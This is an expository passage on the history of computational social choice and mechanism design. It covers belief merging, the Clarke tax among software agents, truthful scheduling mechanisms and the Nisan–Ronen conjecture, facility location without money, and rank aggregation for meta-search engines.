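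One way to get such a ranking is to measure distance. The distance between two worlds is the number of basic statements on which they differ, and the distance from a world to a database is the distance to the nearest world the database allows. In their example, four co-owners of a block of flats discuss building a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park. The constraint is that building two or more will raise the rent. Owners 1 and 2 want all three and don't mind about the rent. Owner 3 wants nothing built and no rent rise. Owner 4 wants the tennis court and the car park without a rent rise, and has no view on the pool. These are some of the possible outcomes:

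| Outcome | Owner 1 | Owner 2 | Owner 3 | Owner 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, rent rises | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Court and car park, rent rises | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Court only, same rent | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Car park only, same rent | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Nothing, same rent | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The sum rule picks the outcome with the smallest total, so the owners build all three. The max rule picks the outcome whose largest distance is smallest, and here five outcomes tie with a largest distance of 2. The max rule also fails some of the nine conditions. A refined version breaks ties by comparing the second-largest distances, then the third-largest, and so on. It meets all nine conditions, and in this example it leaves a tie between building only the court and building only the car park.

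The owners are reporting what they want, so a compromise that none of them asked for may suit them well. Beliefs are different because there may be a right answer. Konieczny and Pino Pérez note that when several doctors recommend different treatments, it is better to choose one treatment than to blend them.

The number of sources also matters more for beliefs than for wishes, because agreement among many sources is good evidence under the assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem. The sum rule takes account of how many sources agree, but the refined max rule would give the same answer here no matter how many more owners shared the wishes of owners 1 and 2. This is a reason to favour the sum rule for beliefs, though a weak one if the databases have copied from one another.

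### Whether Arrow's theorem applies to merging

Distance-based merging avoids Arrow's theorem in two ways. Each database's content and the distance measure determine its ranking of the worlds, so some rankings can't occur. The sum rule also uses the size of each distance, which a ranked ballot doesn't record.

In *Social choice theory, belief merging, and strategy-proofness*, Chopra, Ghose and Meyer let each source assign each possible world any whole number up to a shared maximum, with lower numbers for more plausible worlds. They adapted Arrow's conditions to this setting and proved that some merging methods meet them all.

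An example shows how numbers can help. One source gives world *u* a 0 and world *v* a 1, and another gives *u* a 3 and *v* a 0. The totals are 3 for *u* and 1 for *v*, so *v*, with the lower total, is more plausible overall. If the first source changes its number for *v* to 5, the totals become 3 and 5, and *u* is more plausible. Neither source has changed its order of *u* and *v*, so adding the numbers violates Arrow's independence condition. It satisfies a weaker condition, that the comparison depends only on the numbers the sources give those two worlds.

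This works only if a grade of 3 means the same thing for every source. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that such a common scale is hard to construct. If a source graded worlds from 0 to 2 and must convert its grades to a scale from 0 to 5, its middle grade could become either 2 or 3, and the source may have no basis for choosing.

In 2017 Amílcar Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez proved an Arrow-type impossibility for sources with richer epistemic states, which describe how plausible a source finds different worlds as well as what it believes. Arrow's argument still applies if the independence condition lets a merging method consider only which of two worlds each source finds more plausible, and not by how much. The disagreement is therefore about whether merging may use comparable strengths of belief, much as Arrow and Sen disagreed about comparable utilities.

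Sources can also exaggerate their strengths of belief. In the example with *u* and *v*, the first source got its preferred result by raising a 1 to a 5. Chopra and colleagues imagine robots exploring a planet and reporting to a central robot that plans the next expedition. A robot with its own interest in one region might misreport what it found. Chopra and colleagues propose further conditions that rule out various forms of manipulation, and prove that a merging method can meet both these and their basic conditions. Their result doesn't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns rules that use only rankings.

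### Judgment aggregation

In judgment aggregation, people answer yes or no to a list of logically connected questions, and a method combines their answers. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no method can simultaneously accept all complete and consistent sets of answers, always return a single consistent set, treat people alike, and decide every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone.

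Collecting people's answers to a fixed list of questions can lose information that merging their beliefs would use. Everaere and colleagues give an example in which two people believe "*p* or *q*" and a third believes "*p* or not-*q*". Asked about *p*, all three have to say they don't know. But their beliefs are consistent with each other and together imply *p*, so merging them first gives the answer yes.

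The choice of questions can also determine the result. Suppose four people each believe a different one of the four combinations of truth values for *a* and *b*. If the list asks about every combination except "both true", a majority rejects each one, and the group is left with "both true", which three of the four people reject. If the list also includes "both true", majorities reject all four combinations, which is inconsistent. Merging the four sets of beliefs with the sum rule gives a tie between all the combinations, so the group has no view on *a* or *b*.

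## The 1990s: voting and the Clarke tax among software agents

A program that merges databases has one designer, who can decide how to treat each source. In the early 1990s, some researchers in distributed artificial intelligence, the study of AI systems made of many interacting programs, began studying systems with no single designer. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) gives the example of computers at two rival telephone companies that could save money by sharing message traffic. Each program, or agent, serves its own company, and neither company can order the other's agent to cooperate, so cooperation has to be worthwhile for both.

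Software agents that had to make a joint decision usually negotiated, exchanging offers until they agreed. In *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents* (1991), Eithan Ephrati and Jeffrey Rosenschein of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem proposed that agents vote instead. They argued that negotiation mainly serves to reveal agents' preferences, since the best joint decision can be calculated once those are known. A voting rule that got agents to report their preferences honestly would reveal them more directly.

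An ordinary voting rule would not guarantee that agents vote honestly, because of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Ephrati and Rosenschein cite. They also object that rankings leave out how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another. Agents could instead bid money on each outcome. The outcome with the highest total would win, and the agents would pay what they bid. But an agent that expects its favourite to win anyway will bid less than that outcome is worth to it, and if several agents do this, a worse outcome may win.

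### How the tax works

Edward Clarke, an American economist, had published a solution in 1971. It belongs to a family of payment rules under which each participant does best by reporting honestly. Few economists noticed it, which *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* (Tideman and Tullock, 1976) attributes partly to Clarke's difficult writing style. Under Clarke's rule, each agent declares a value for every possible state of the world, and the state with the highest total wins. An agent pays only if its declaration changes the winner, and the payment equals the total declared value that the others lose from the change.

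For a given agent, let *O*(*s*) be the total value that all the other agents declare for state *s*. Let *w* be the winner, and *w′* the state that would win if this agent did not vote. Then:

tax = *O*(*w′*) − *O*(*w*)

Ephrati and Rosenschein's example has five agents and three states.

| Agent | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Totals without this agent | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | −33 | 6 | −46, 23, 23 | 0 |
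| 2 | −36 | 12 | 24 | 17, −22, 5 | 12 |
| 3 | −9 | 24 | −15 | −10, −34, 44 | 0 |
| 4 | −18 | −15 | 33 | −1, 5, −4 | 9 |
| 5 | 17 | 2 | −19 | −36, −12, 48 | 0 |
| Total | −19 | −10 | 29 | | 21 |

State 3 wins. Without agent 2, state 1 would have beaten it 17 to 5, so agent 2 pays 12. Without agent 4, state 2 would have beaten it 5 to −4, so agent 4 pays 9. The other three pay nothing because state 3 would still win or tie for first if any one of them were removed.

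Agent 2 can't gain by understating its preference for state 3. It values state 3 at 60 more than state 1, and declaring any difference above 12 gives the same winner and the same tax. If it declares less than 12, it avoids the tax but gets state 1 and loses 60. Agent 5 can't gain by exaggerating either. It prefers state 1 to state 3 by 36, but to make state 1 win it would have to overcome the others' margin of 84 and pay that amount in tax.

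In general, an agent that values the winner at *v*(*w*) ends up with *v*(*w*) + *O*(*w*) − *O*(*w′*) after tax. It can't affect the last term, so it wants the state with the largest *v* + *O*, which is the state the rule selects if the agent declares its true values. This holds whatever the other agents declare, so the agent doesn't need to predict their votes. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick had looked for rules that make a useful lie hard to compute, but under the Clarke tax a single agent has no useful lie.

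The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply because each result includes both a state and payments, and the rule assumes every agent prefers to pay less. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because the rule uses the size of the declared values. If the same five agents voted using only their rankings, they would produce a majority cycle: state 1 beats state 3, state 3 beats state 2, and state 2 beats state 1, each by 3 to 2.

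### Putting a value on a state

Clarke had people in mind, who can be asked what an outcome is worth to them, whereas a program needs a method for calculating it. Ephrati and Rosenschein compared three methods in a blocks world, a standard test problem in which agents rearrange coloured blocks on a table. Agent 1 wants the green block at position 3 and the white block at position 2. Agent 2 wants the white block on the green one and the red block on the white one. Agent 3 wants the white block at position 3 with another block on top of it. Each move costs 1, and each agent values its goal at the number of moves it would need to reach it alone, which is 2 for agent 1, 3 for agent 2 and 4 for agent 3.

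Under the simplest method, an agent gives a state full value if it meets the agent's whole goal and zero otherwise. Agent 3 then gets everything it wants for a tax of 3, and the others get no compromise. Under a second method, an agent gives a state credit for each part of the goal that it meets. Agent 3 still gets its way, for a tax of 1.5. Partial credit can also be misleading. For example, Agent 2 gives half marks to a state with red on white, although it would have to take red off again to put white on green.

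The third method subtracts the cost of the moves still needed to reach the goal from the goal's value. These are the values for four of the six candidate states; the other two have lower totals than the winner.

| Agent | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

State 3 wins and nobody pays tax. It doesn't completely meet any agent's goal, but each agent is one move from its goal. The example favours the third method, though that method takes the most work because the agent has to plan a route to its goal from every state on the list.

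### Who draws up the list

Someone also has to decide which states the agents vote on. Adding up fixed values avoids the Borda rule's problem with clones, but a state left off the ballot still can't win. Ephrati and Rosenschein had the agents report their goals to a generator, which pooled the conditions in those goals and listed every maximal set of conditions that can hold together.

They argued that agents have no reason to report false goals at this stage. Asking for too much may keep a useful compromise off the list, and asking for too little may remove the state the agent really wants. Their argument depends on keeping the list separate from the vote. If the generator simply picked the state that met the most conditions, agent 1 could get state 1 chosen by adding more conditions that hold in state 1 to its goal.

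Dividing the work causes a similar problem. If agents who get more of what they want must do more of the work, which seems fair, an agent could do little or none by reporting a goal far from the likely result. Ephrati and Rosenschein concluded that each agent's share must be fixed in advance, for example by dividing the work equally.

### Where the money goes

The tax must not go back to the voters, because an agent could then gain by lying. Suppose the agents in the blocks world split the tax equally. Agent 1 could declare 5 for state 1 and −2 for state 3, leaving its other values unchanged. States 2 and 4 then tie at 5, and if state 2 wins, agents 2 and 3 pay 2 each. Agent 1 gets nothing from state 2, but its third of the tax is 1.33, which is more than the 1 it would have got from state 3 had it been honest.

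Throwing the money away keeps agents honest but leaves them worse off than they could be. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont had proved in the 1970s that when agents' values are unrestricted, no payment rule, Clarke's or any other, can always choose the state with the highest total value, make honesty the best policy and balance its payments. Tideman and Tullock thought the waste would be tiny in a large electorate, where one vote rarely changes the result. Groups of software agents may be much smaller, and in the five-agent example the tax takes 21 of the 29 units of total value.

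As a remedy, Ephrati and Rosenschein proposed dividing the society of agents into separate voting groups and giving each group's tax to agents outside it. Agents whose goals involve the same blocks, or whose plans interfere with each other, vote together. An agent could also pay by doing work for outsiders later, which removes the need for a shared currency but requires someone to record and enforce the debts. Ephrati and Rosenschein left enforcement as an open question, and wondered whether an agent could keep joining new groups to avoid paying.

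### Scheduling meetings with points

In 1994, Ephrati, Zlotkin and Rosenschein described a more practical version in *A Non-manipulable Meeting Scheduling System*. It replaced money with "convenience points", which an organisation gives its staff and takes back as tax. In their example, one user gives the evening 5 points, a second gives midday 4, and a third gives the morning 7 and midday 4. Midday wins with 8 points. Without a tax, the third user could get the morning by hiding the 4 points for midday. With the tax, the third user is taxed 1 point for answering honestly, for a net gain of 3, but would be taxed 5 points after lying, for a net gain of 2.

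A user who gets their way at others' expense has fewer points for the next meeting, so influence tends to even out. The rule limits the points a user can put on any one time slot, not the total they can use. Ephrati and colleagues show why with users who have 69, 20 and 80 points. If the limit applied to the total, the second user, who likes midday and evening equally, would have to put 10 on each, and the morning would beat the evening by 80 to 79. If midday were unavailable, the second user could put all 20 on the evening, which would then win 89 to 80, so a losing option would again affect the result.

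Their other claims are weaker. They say that the rule always elects a Condorcet winner, but this is true only if the option with more points, rather than more voters, wins each head-to-head contest. If two users each value the morning at 1 and a third values the evening at 10, the evening wins although a majority prefers the morning. In proving that honesty is a user's best strategy, they also consider each meeting separately and assume that a point is worth one unit of convenience. But points are useful only for influencing later meetings, so a user who plans ahead may value them differently.

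The scheme also relies on central control, which a group of independent agents would lack. The organisation has to issue the points, stop users from trading them, see everyone's calendar and make people attend. Ephrati and colleagues describe a more private version, but it guarantees only a Nash equilibrium, meaning that honesty is each user's best choice as long as the others are honest too.

### Voting on plans and keeping votes private

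Ephrati and Rosenschein worked on the remaining practical problems for several years. In 1993 they proposed that agents vote step by step as they build a joint plan, so they would not have to compare complete outcomes at the start. In *Distributed consensus mechanisms for self-interested heterogeneous agents* (1993), they replaced the central vote counter with several schemes that spread the counting among the agents, so that the system no longer depends on one machine and fewer agents see how any individual voted. They also considered giving some agents more influence than others. In *Deriving consensus in multiagent systems* (1996), they presented the Clarke tax as a general method for reaching agreement without requiring agents to reveal every preference or list all the alternatives first.

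Privacy remained a research problem. In *Decentralized Voting with Unconditional Privacy*, Brandt and Sandholm studied secret voting without a central authority. In *Efficiency and Privacy Tradeoffs in Mechanism Design*, Sui and Boutilier studied how much efficiency a group must give up to keep more of its members' preferences private.

### Negotiation without payments

Rosenschein was also working with Gilad Zlotkin on rules under which agents would negotiate honestly. They imagined companies meeting to agree on a protocol before each built its own agent, as engineers agree on technical standards. Zlotkin and Rosenschein thought game theory suited programs better than people in some ways, because a program does follow a strategy fixed in advance. In one of their protocols, both agents make offers at the same time and can never demand more than they did before. If neither concedes in any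 round, the negotiation fails.

Their best-known example has two postmen who can exchange letters before setting out. Without an exchange, each would walk 8 units, but one of them could deliver all the letters in 8 units. If both are honest, they toss a coin for the whole job and each expects to walk 4. But if the first postman hides a letter to a nearby house, his declared round is only 6 units. He can then refuse to do the whole job because it is longer than his declared round, so the second postman delivers all the declared letters. The first walks 2 units to deliver the hidden one.

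Zlotkin and Rosenschein's solution was to assign all the declared work to one agent, chosen by a weighted coin toss. The agents choose the weight that maximises the product of their expected savings. The first postman now has a 3/8 chance of walking the full 8 units, and otherwise walks 2 to deliver his hidden letter. His expected distance is 4.25 units, so the lie makes him slightly worse off.

The weighted coin doesn't stop every lie. A postman can claim to have a letter that doesn't exist and write it on the spot if someone asks for it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that no agent can gain by lying under the weighted coin if the domain is concave, meaning that an extra task never adds more work to a large set of tasks than to a smaller set contained in it. Some shared database searches satisfy this condition, but postal rounds generally do not.

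They objected to the Clarke tax because it needs an explicit way to transfer value and then wastes what it collects. Their method avoids both problems because agents exchange work, and chances of having to do work, instead of money. However, its strongest guarantee holds only for jobs with this cost structure, whereas the Clarke tax works for any list of states that agents can value in a common unit.

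### Money and collusion

Using a common unit brings back the old problem of comparing people's utilities. Money makes different agents' declarations comparable, but it measures what their owners will pay, so a rich owner's mild preference can outweigh a poor owner's urgent need. Equal allowances of points reduce this inequality, but a point may still mean more to one person than to another. Losers also get no compensation, because agents would exaggerate their losses to claim it. In the five-agent example, agent 5 ends up with −19. Ephrati and colleagues say that a user can only gain by taking part, but they compare taking part with staying silent while the others decide, not with leaving the group.

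Collusion is a more direct threat, and Ephrati and Rosenschein left it for future work. Suppose agents 3 and 5, who both prefer state 2 to state 3, each add 100 to their declared value for state 2. State 2 then wins with 190. Neither agent pays any tax, because state 2 would still win if either one's vote were removed. Agent 3 gains 39 and agent 5 gains 21, while the group's true total falls from 29 to −10. If agent 3 tried this alone, it would pay a tax of 78 and end up worse off. The two agents don't need to pay each other, and neither would gain by going back on the deal. Two companies would have to arrange such a deal, but a single builder who entered two agents in the same vote could program it into both.

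## 1999 onward: algorithmic mechanism design, with and without money

The Clarke tax and the postmen's weighted coin are examples of mechanism design, which means choosing rules so that participants who follow their own interests still produce a good outcome. Economists had developed the field to study how a group can reach a joint decision when each member's preferences are private, with particular attention to auctions. Nisan and Ronen (2001) brought the field into theoretical computer science with *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, which first appeared as a conference paper in 1999. They cited Ephrati and Rosenschein's work on the Clarke tax and took the word "agent" from distributed artificial intelligence.

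The internet motivated Nisan and Ronen's work. Designers of network protocols had assumed that every computer would follow its instructions unless it was faulty or malicious. But computers on the internet belong to different people, who may change the software for their own benefit. Routers passed on strangers' messages for free, probably because this cost their owners very little. Nisan and Ronen expected that to change once people sent large amounts of video.

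### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves family

A mechanism takes the agents' reports and returns an outcome and a payment for each agent. Computer scientists call a strategyproof mechanism truthful. The best-known family of truthful mechanisms, which includes the Clarke tax, is called VCG after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. A VCG mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest total declared value. It then pays each agent the total value that the others declare for that outcome, plus or minus an amount that the agent's own report can't affect. Each agent's payoff therefore rises and falls with the total value, as under the Clarke tax.

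Nisan and Ronen applied this to sending a message through a network in which each link has a different owner, who alone knows what it costs to carry the message. Suppose the cheapest route has two links that cost 2 and 3, and the only other route costs 9. The owner of the first link receives 9 − 3 = 6, the highest cost they could have declared without losing the job. Declaring a lower cost doesn't change the payment. The other owner receives 9 − 2 = 7, so the sender pays a total of 13 for a route that costs 5.

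### Scheduling and the price of honesty

The paper's main problem, which VCG payments don't solve, is how to divide a list of tasks among *n* machines so that the last task finishes as early as possible. Only a machine's owner knows how long it would take on each task, and each owner wants the highest payment for the least working time. The owners don't care when the last task finishes, so, unlike in voting, the designer's goal isn't a combination of the participants' preferences.

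Nisan and Ronen's mechanism gives each task to the machine whose owner declares the shortest time, and pays that owner the second-shortest declared time. This is a VCG mechanism and therefore truthful, but it minimises total work, not the finishing time. Suppose there are five tasks and five machines, and each task takes 60 minutes on the first machine and 61 on any other. The first machine gets every task and finishes after 300 minutes, although the five machines could finish in 61 by taking one task each.

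The resulting schedule takes at most *n* times as long as the best one. It finishes within the total of the shortest times declared for each task. Even the best schedule must divide at least that much work among *n* machines, so at least one machine must work for at least 1/*n* of that total. Computer scientists call the worst-case factor, here *n*, an approximation ratio.

Nisan and Ronen also proved that no deterministic truthful mechanism can have a ratio below 2. An owner's payment for a given set of tasks can't depend on that owner's report, because the owner would otherwise report whatever brought the highest payment. Each owner in effect faces a fixed price list and gets the most profitable set of tasks.

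Suppose two machines each need an hour for any of four tasks, and the mechanism assigns two tasks to each. The first machine then becomes almost instantaneous at its own two tasks and slightly slower at the others. Its prices haven't changed and its current set is now even more attractive, so it must keep exactly that set. The second machine still works for two hours, although moving one of its tasks to the first machine would finish everything in little more than one hour. A similar change works for other initial divisions.

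Nisan and Ronen conjectured that the true limit was *n*, so that no deterministic truthful mechanism could improve on their simple one. For two decades, other researchers raised the lower bound only from 2 to 3. In *On the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2020), George Christodoulou, Elias Koutsoupias and Annamária Kovács raised it to 1 + √(*n* − 1), which is 11 for 101 machines. They then proved the full conjecture in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023).

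Their proof uses a scheduling problem shaped like a star. The machine at the centre shares one task with each of the other *n* − 1 machines, meaning that any machine outside the pair would take extremely long to do that task. Each outer machine needs an hour for its task. Christodoulou and colleagues show that for any truthful mechanism with a ratio of at most *n*, there is a star in which the centre gets all the shared tasks, although these take it nearly *n* − 1 hours in total. Adding a one-hour task that only the centre can reasonably do brings its total to nearly *n* hours, while the best schedule takes about one.

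The proof holds however much computing power is available. If the machines' speeds were public, a known polynomial-time algorithm could always find a schedule that takes at most twice the shortest possible time. With a hundred machines, limited computing time therefore lengthens the schedule by at most a factor of 2, whereas ensuring honest reports can lengthen it by a factor of 100. In this problem, incentives are a far greater obstacle than the computational difficulty that Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick had studied in elections.

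Lotteries reduce the loss from requiring truthfulness. For two machines, Nisan and Ronen tossed a coin over each task and gave it to the machine that won the toss, unless that machine took more than 4/3 as long as the other. With suitable payments this is truthful, and its ratio of 7/4 is below the deterministic limit of 2. Researchers long had no proof that the ratio for lotteries had to grow with the number of machines, *n*. *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2026), *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (Li, 2026) and *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (2026) all prove that it is at least (*n* + 1)/2, even if honesty only has to be best on average over the lottery.

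Li's argument uses the star again, with every task taking one hour on the machines that can reasonably do it. If only one shared task is present, a rule that treats machines alike must give it to the centre or the outer machine with probability one half each. Li shows that truthfulness allows these probabilities to carry over to the full star. The centre's expected work is then 1 + (*n* − 1)/2 = (*n* + 1)/2 hours. Li also gives a mechanism that achieves a ratio of (*n* + 1)/2 for seven or more machines. With ten machines, the best truthful lottery has a ratio of 5.5, compared with 10 for the best deterministic rule.

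The loss disappears if the organiser can see how long each task really took before paying. Nisan and Ronen's mechanism then pays each owner for the time worked, minus the finishing time of the whole schedule, calculated from that owner's actual times and the others' declared ones. In their example, one machine needs 10, 30 and 45 units of time for three tasks, and the other needs 100, 60 and 100. The best schedule gives only the second task to the second machine and finishes in 60. If the first owner avoids the third task by claiming it would take 200, the schedule finishes in 100 and the owner ends up 40 worse off. The payments can be adjusted further so that honest owners never lose money.

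### Why shortcuts break VCG

This mechanism has to find the best schedule, which is NP-hard, and VCG mechanisms often need similarly difficult calculations. The usual example is a combinatorial auction, in which people bid on packages of items and the auctioneer looks for the most valuable set of bids that don't overlap. A simple shortcut is to accept the highest bid, then repeatedly accept the next-highest bid that doesn't overlap with any already accepted.

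Suppose an auctioneer is selling two items. Ann would pay 10 for both together, Bob 8 for the first alone, and Carol 7 for the second alone. With an exact calculation, Bob and Carol win, for a total value of 15. Without Bob, the others could have got 10 instead of 7, so he pays 3. By the same reasoning Carol pays 2.

With the shortcut, Ann's bid of 10 wins. If the auctioneer keeps the VCG payment formula, she pays the 15 that Bob and Carol would otherwise have got, 5 more than the items are worth to her. She would have done better to bid less than 8. Bob can also gain by lying. If he bids 11, the shortcut accepts his bid and then Carol's, and he pays 3 for an item worth 8 to him.

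Bob's lie also raises the total value from 10 to 15. VCG payments still reward him for improving the overall outcome, but honest bids no longer produce the best one, so he gains by correcting the auctioneer's mistake. To do this safely, he has to know the other bids. If Carol had not taken part, he would have paid 10 after bidding 11 and taken the items from Ann, who valued them more.

Nisan and Ronen proved that their mechanism for observed working times is no longer truthful if it uses any approximation algorithm that sometimes misses the best schedule, and noted that a similar argument applies to VCG. A fast truthful mechanism therefore requires designing the approximation and the payments together. Nisan and Ronen did this for a fixed number of machines with known limits on task times. Their mechanism rounds the times before calculating both the schedule and the part of the payment that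 depends on it, and its finishing time can be as close to the best possible as the designer likes.

### A library on a street

Payments are not always possible. In *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, which had circulated since 2008, Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013) point out that online payments raise security and banking problems, and that ethics or law rules out money in political decisions and organ donation. Without payments, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies unless voters' preferences have special structure. Procaccia and Tennenholtz therefore chose a very structured problem, placing a public facility such as a library on a street where each resident wants it as close to home as possible.

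Suppose five residents live 0, 1, 2, 6 and 10 kilometres along the street. Placing the library at the median, 2, minimises the total distance, because moving it a little in either direction takes it further from three residents and closer to only two. Choosing the median is also strategyproof, as with the tax rates discussed earlier, and even residents who lie together can't all gain. A strategyproof rule can therefore achieve the smallest possible total distance in this problem.

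If the aim is instead to minimise the largest distance anyone has to travel, the best place is halfway between the two outermost residents, at 5. But the resident at 6 could claim to live at 12, which would move the midpoint to 6. The median remains strategyproof, and nobody has to travel farther to it than the distance between the outermost residents. Any location would make someone travel at least half that distance, so the median is within a factor of 2 of the best.

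No deterministic strategyproof rule has a smaller factor. Suppose one did, and two residents report 0 and 10. The library must go strictly between them, because at either end one resident would travel 10, when neither needs to travel more than 5. Say it goes to 6. Now suppose the second resident really lives at 6. If both are honest, the library must go strictly between 0 and 6, but the second resident can bring it to 6 by claiming to live at 10, so the rule is not strategyproof. The same argument works for any other point between 0 and 10.

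Procaccia and Tennenholtz do better with a lottery that chooses the leftmost reported home with probability 1/4, the rightmost with probability 1/4, and the midpoint with probability 1/2. With homes at 0 and 10 kilometres, the expected largest distance is 7.5 kilometres, which is 3/2 times the best possible. If the rightmost resident reports a home 2 kilometres too far right, the midpoint moves 1 kilometre closer with probability 1/2, but the rightmost option moves 2 kilometres past their home with probability 1/4, and the two effects cancel. Procaccia and Tennenholtz also proved that no strategyproof lottery has a ratio below 3/2.

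These factors measure how much is lost by ruling out payments, since a truthful mechanism with payments could choose the midpoint. They stay the same however many residents there are, while the loss from requiring truthfulness in scheduling grows with the number of machines. The street problem is much easier because each resident has only one private number, whereas a machine's owner has one for every task.

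Other researchers soon applied the approach to dividing items, matching, and groups that choose some of their own members. In 2002, Conitzer and Sandholm had already proposed automated mechanism design, a different way to use special structure. The designer lists the possible outcomes, the preferences each participant might have, and how likely those preferences are. A computer then searches for the rule with the best expected result among those under which nobody gains by lying. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem need not prevent a good rule, because the rule only has to work for the listed preferences. If the rule may use lotteries, the search is quick for a small, fixed number of participants. Without lotteries it is generally NP-hard, and in both cases the number of combinations of preferences grows exponentially with the number of participants.

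### Where mechanism design ends and social choice begins

Algorithmic mechanism design grew alongside computational social choice, the research field that studies collective decisions with the tools of computer science. The two have different habits:

| | Algorithmic mechanism design | Computational social choice |
|---|---|---|
| Typical objective | Optimise a number, such as finishing time or total value | Meet conditions such as unanimity, or compute the result of a given rule |
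| Money | Usually available | Usually absent |
| Strategic behaviour | The central problem | One problem among several |
| Main conferences | Theoretical computer science; economics and computation | Artificial intelligence; multiagent systems; economics and computation; the COMSOC workshops |

Money also affects what participants report. Most social choice theory uses rankings because, as Brandt and colleagues note in their 2012 survey, it has no common unit such as money. Procaccia and Tennenholtz use distance as the unit, but their ratios depend on the assumption that a kilometre is equally bad for every resident.

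Researchers disagree about where the border between computational social choice and mechanism design lies. The handbook that Brandt and colleagues edited in 2016 includes chapters on manipulation, control and bribery but excludes both auction theory and approximate mechanism design without money, although Procaccia and Conitzer were among its editors. In the foreword, the economist Hervé Moulin credits Arrow's 1951 book with starting mechanism design, and describes computational social choice as a dialogue between economists on the "normative side of mechanism design" and computer scientists. Procaccia and Tennenholtz suggest that research on making manipulation computationally hard could arguably count as mechanism design without money.

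The more important difference is how researchers treat impossibility theorems. Economists who studied mechanisms without money usually asked whether a rule had a given property, such as never choosing one outcome when everybody would prefer another. Procaccia and Tennenholtz instead accepted an outcome that was not the best and calculated how much worse than the best it could be. This requires a numerical measure of how good an outcome is, which Arrow had deliberately avoided.

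## 2000 to 2016: from web search to an organised field

Around the time Nisan and Ronen were studying the computers that carry the internet's traffic, other computer scientists noticed that voting theory applied to the web's contents. Search engines rank pages, customers rate films, and pages link to other pages. Programs have to combine many of these judgements into a single list.

### Merging search results

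In early 2001 there were at least 24 general-purpose search engines. None covered the whole web, and people who made web pages manipulated all of them to rank higher than they deserved, a practice known as spam. In *Rank aggregation methods for the Web*, Dwork, Kumar and colleagues studied meta-search engines, which send a query to several search engines and merge the results. They treated the engines as voters and the pages as candidates. Unlike political elections, which usually have many voters and few candidates, meta-search has a handful of voters and hundreds of candidates. The ballots are also incomplete, because each engine returns only its top results.

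Dwork and colleagues counted a page as spam if an engine ranked it higher than a typical user would. They assumed that most engines order any two pages as most human evaluators would, so a spam page loses a head-to-head vote against every good page. Kemeny's rule then puts spam pages at the bottom because it satisfies the extended Condorcet criterion, which requires that if the alternatives split into two groups, and a majority prefers every member of the first to every member of the second, the whole first group ranks higher. If most engines rank a spam page too high, the assumption fails and no way of combining their lists can correct the mistake.

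Suppose three engines rank three good pages, A, B and C, and a spam page, S:

| | Engine 1 | Engine 2 | Engine 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | S | A | B |
| Second | A | B | A |
| Third | B | C | C |
| Fourth | C | S | S |

The Borda totals are 7 for A, 6 for B, 3 for S and 2 for C, so the spam page, S, ranks above C even though two of the three engines put S last. The Kemeny ranking is A, B, C, S, which has 4 pairwise disagreements with the lists, while the Borda ranking has 5.

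Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick had shown that computing a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard when the number of voters is unlimited. Dwork and colleagues proved that it remains NP-hard with only four complete lists, so having few search engines doesn't make the problem easy. They left the case of three lists open. With two lists, either one is already a Kemeny ranking.

Dwork and colleagues offered two substitutes. The first uses the footrule distance, which adds up how far each page moves between two lists. Between engines 1 and 2, S moves three places and the other pages move one each, for a total of 6, while the lists disagree on 3 pairs. The footrule distance is always between one and two times the number of disagreements. It is easier to minimise, because the distance a page adds in a given position doesn't depend on where the other pages go. A computer can therefore find the best match of pages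 to positions in polynomial time, and the resulting ranking has at most twice as many disagreements as the Kemeny ranking. This guarantee holds only for complete lists. For incomplete ones, they used an adjusted distance that had no such guarantee but worked well in their tests.

The second substitute, local Kemenization, repairs a ranking produced by another method. It takes the pages in order, adds each to the bottom of a new list, and moves it up as long as a majority prefers it to the page just above. Starting from the Borda ranking in the example, A, B and S keep their order. C enters below S, moves above it because two engines prefer C, and stops below B, which gives the Kemeny ranking.

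Local Kemenization always meets the extended Condorcet criterion and never adds disagreements, but when lists are incomplete it can end with far more disagreements than the Kemeny ranking. Suppose one engine returns only A and then B, another only B and then C, and a hundred others only C and then A. The procedure can stop at the ranking A, B, C, which has 100 disagreements, because swapping any two neighbours would add one. The Kemeny ranking is C, A, B, with one disagreement.

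Dwork and colleagues tested their methods with 38 queries on seven search engines, using the top 100 results from each. About two thirds of the pages appeared on only one engine's list. The Borda ranking differed from the engines' rankings on 22 per cent of pairs on average, and the best method differed on about 10 per cent. That method, which resembles the Copeland rule, models a reader who repeatedly picks another page at random and moves to it if most of the engines that list both pages rank the new one higher. It then ranks pages by how much time the reader spends on them. Local Kemenization improved the methods by about 1 to 3 per cent.

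These figures measure closeness to the engines' lists, not whether users liked the results. The evidence on spam was a few chosen examples, such as a page that one engine ranked 4th and that the best method, with local Kemenization, ranked 63rd. Ali and Meila later compared 104 algorithms and combinations of them for Kemeny's rule. They found that practical problems differ according to whether the rankings show strong, weak or no consensus, and proposed a quick test to tell these cases apart.

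The voting rule now had a different purpose, however. A meta-search engine relies on majorities because they are probably more accurate, which is closer to Condorcet's reasoning about juries than to Arrow's about citizens. Brandt and colleagues note in their 2012 survey that fairness to the voters is not a goal in itself when the voters are search engines.

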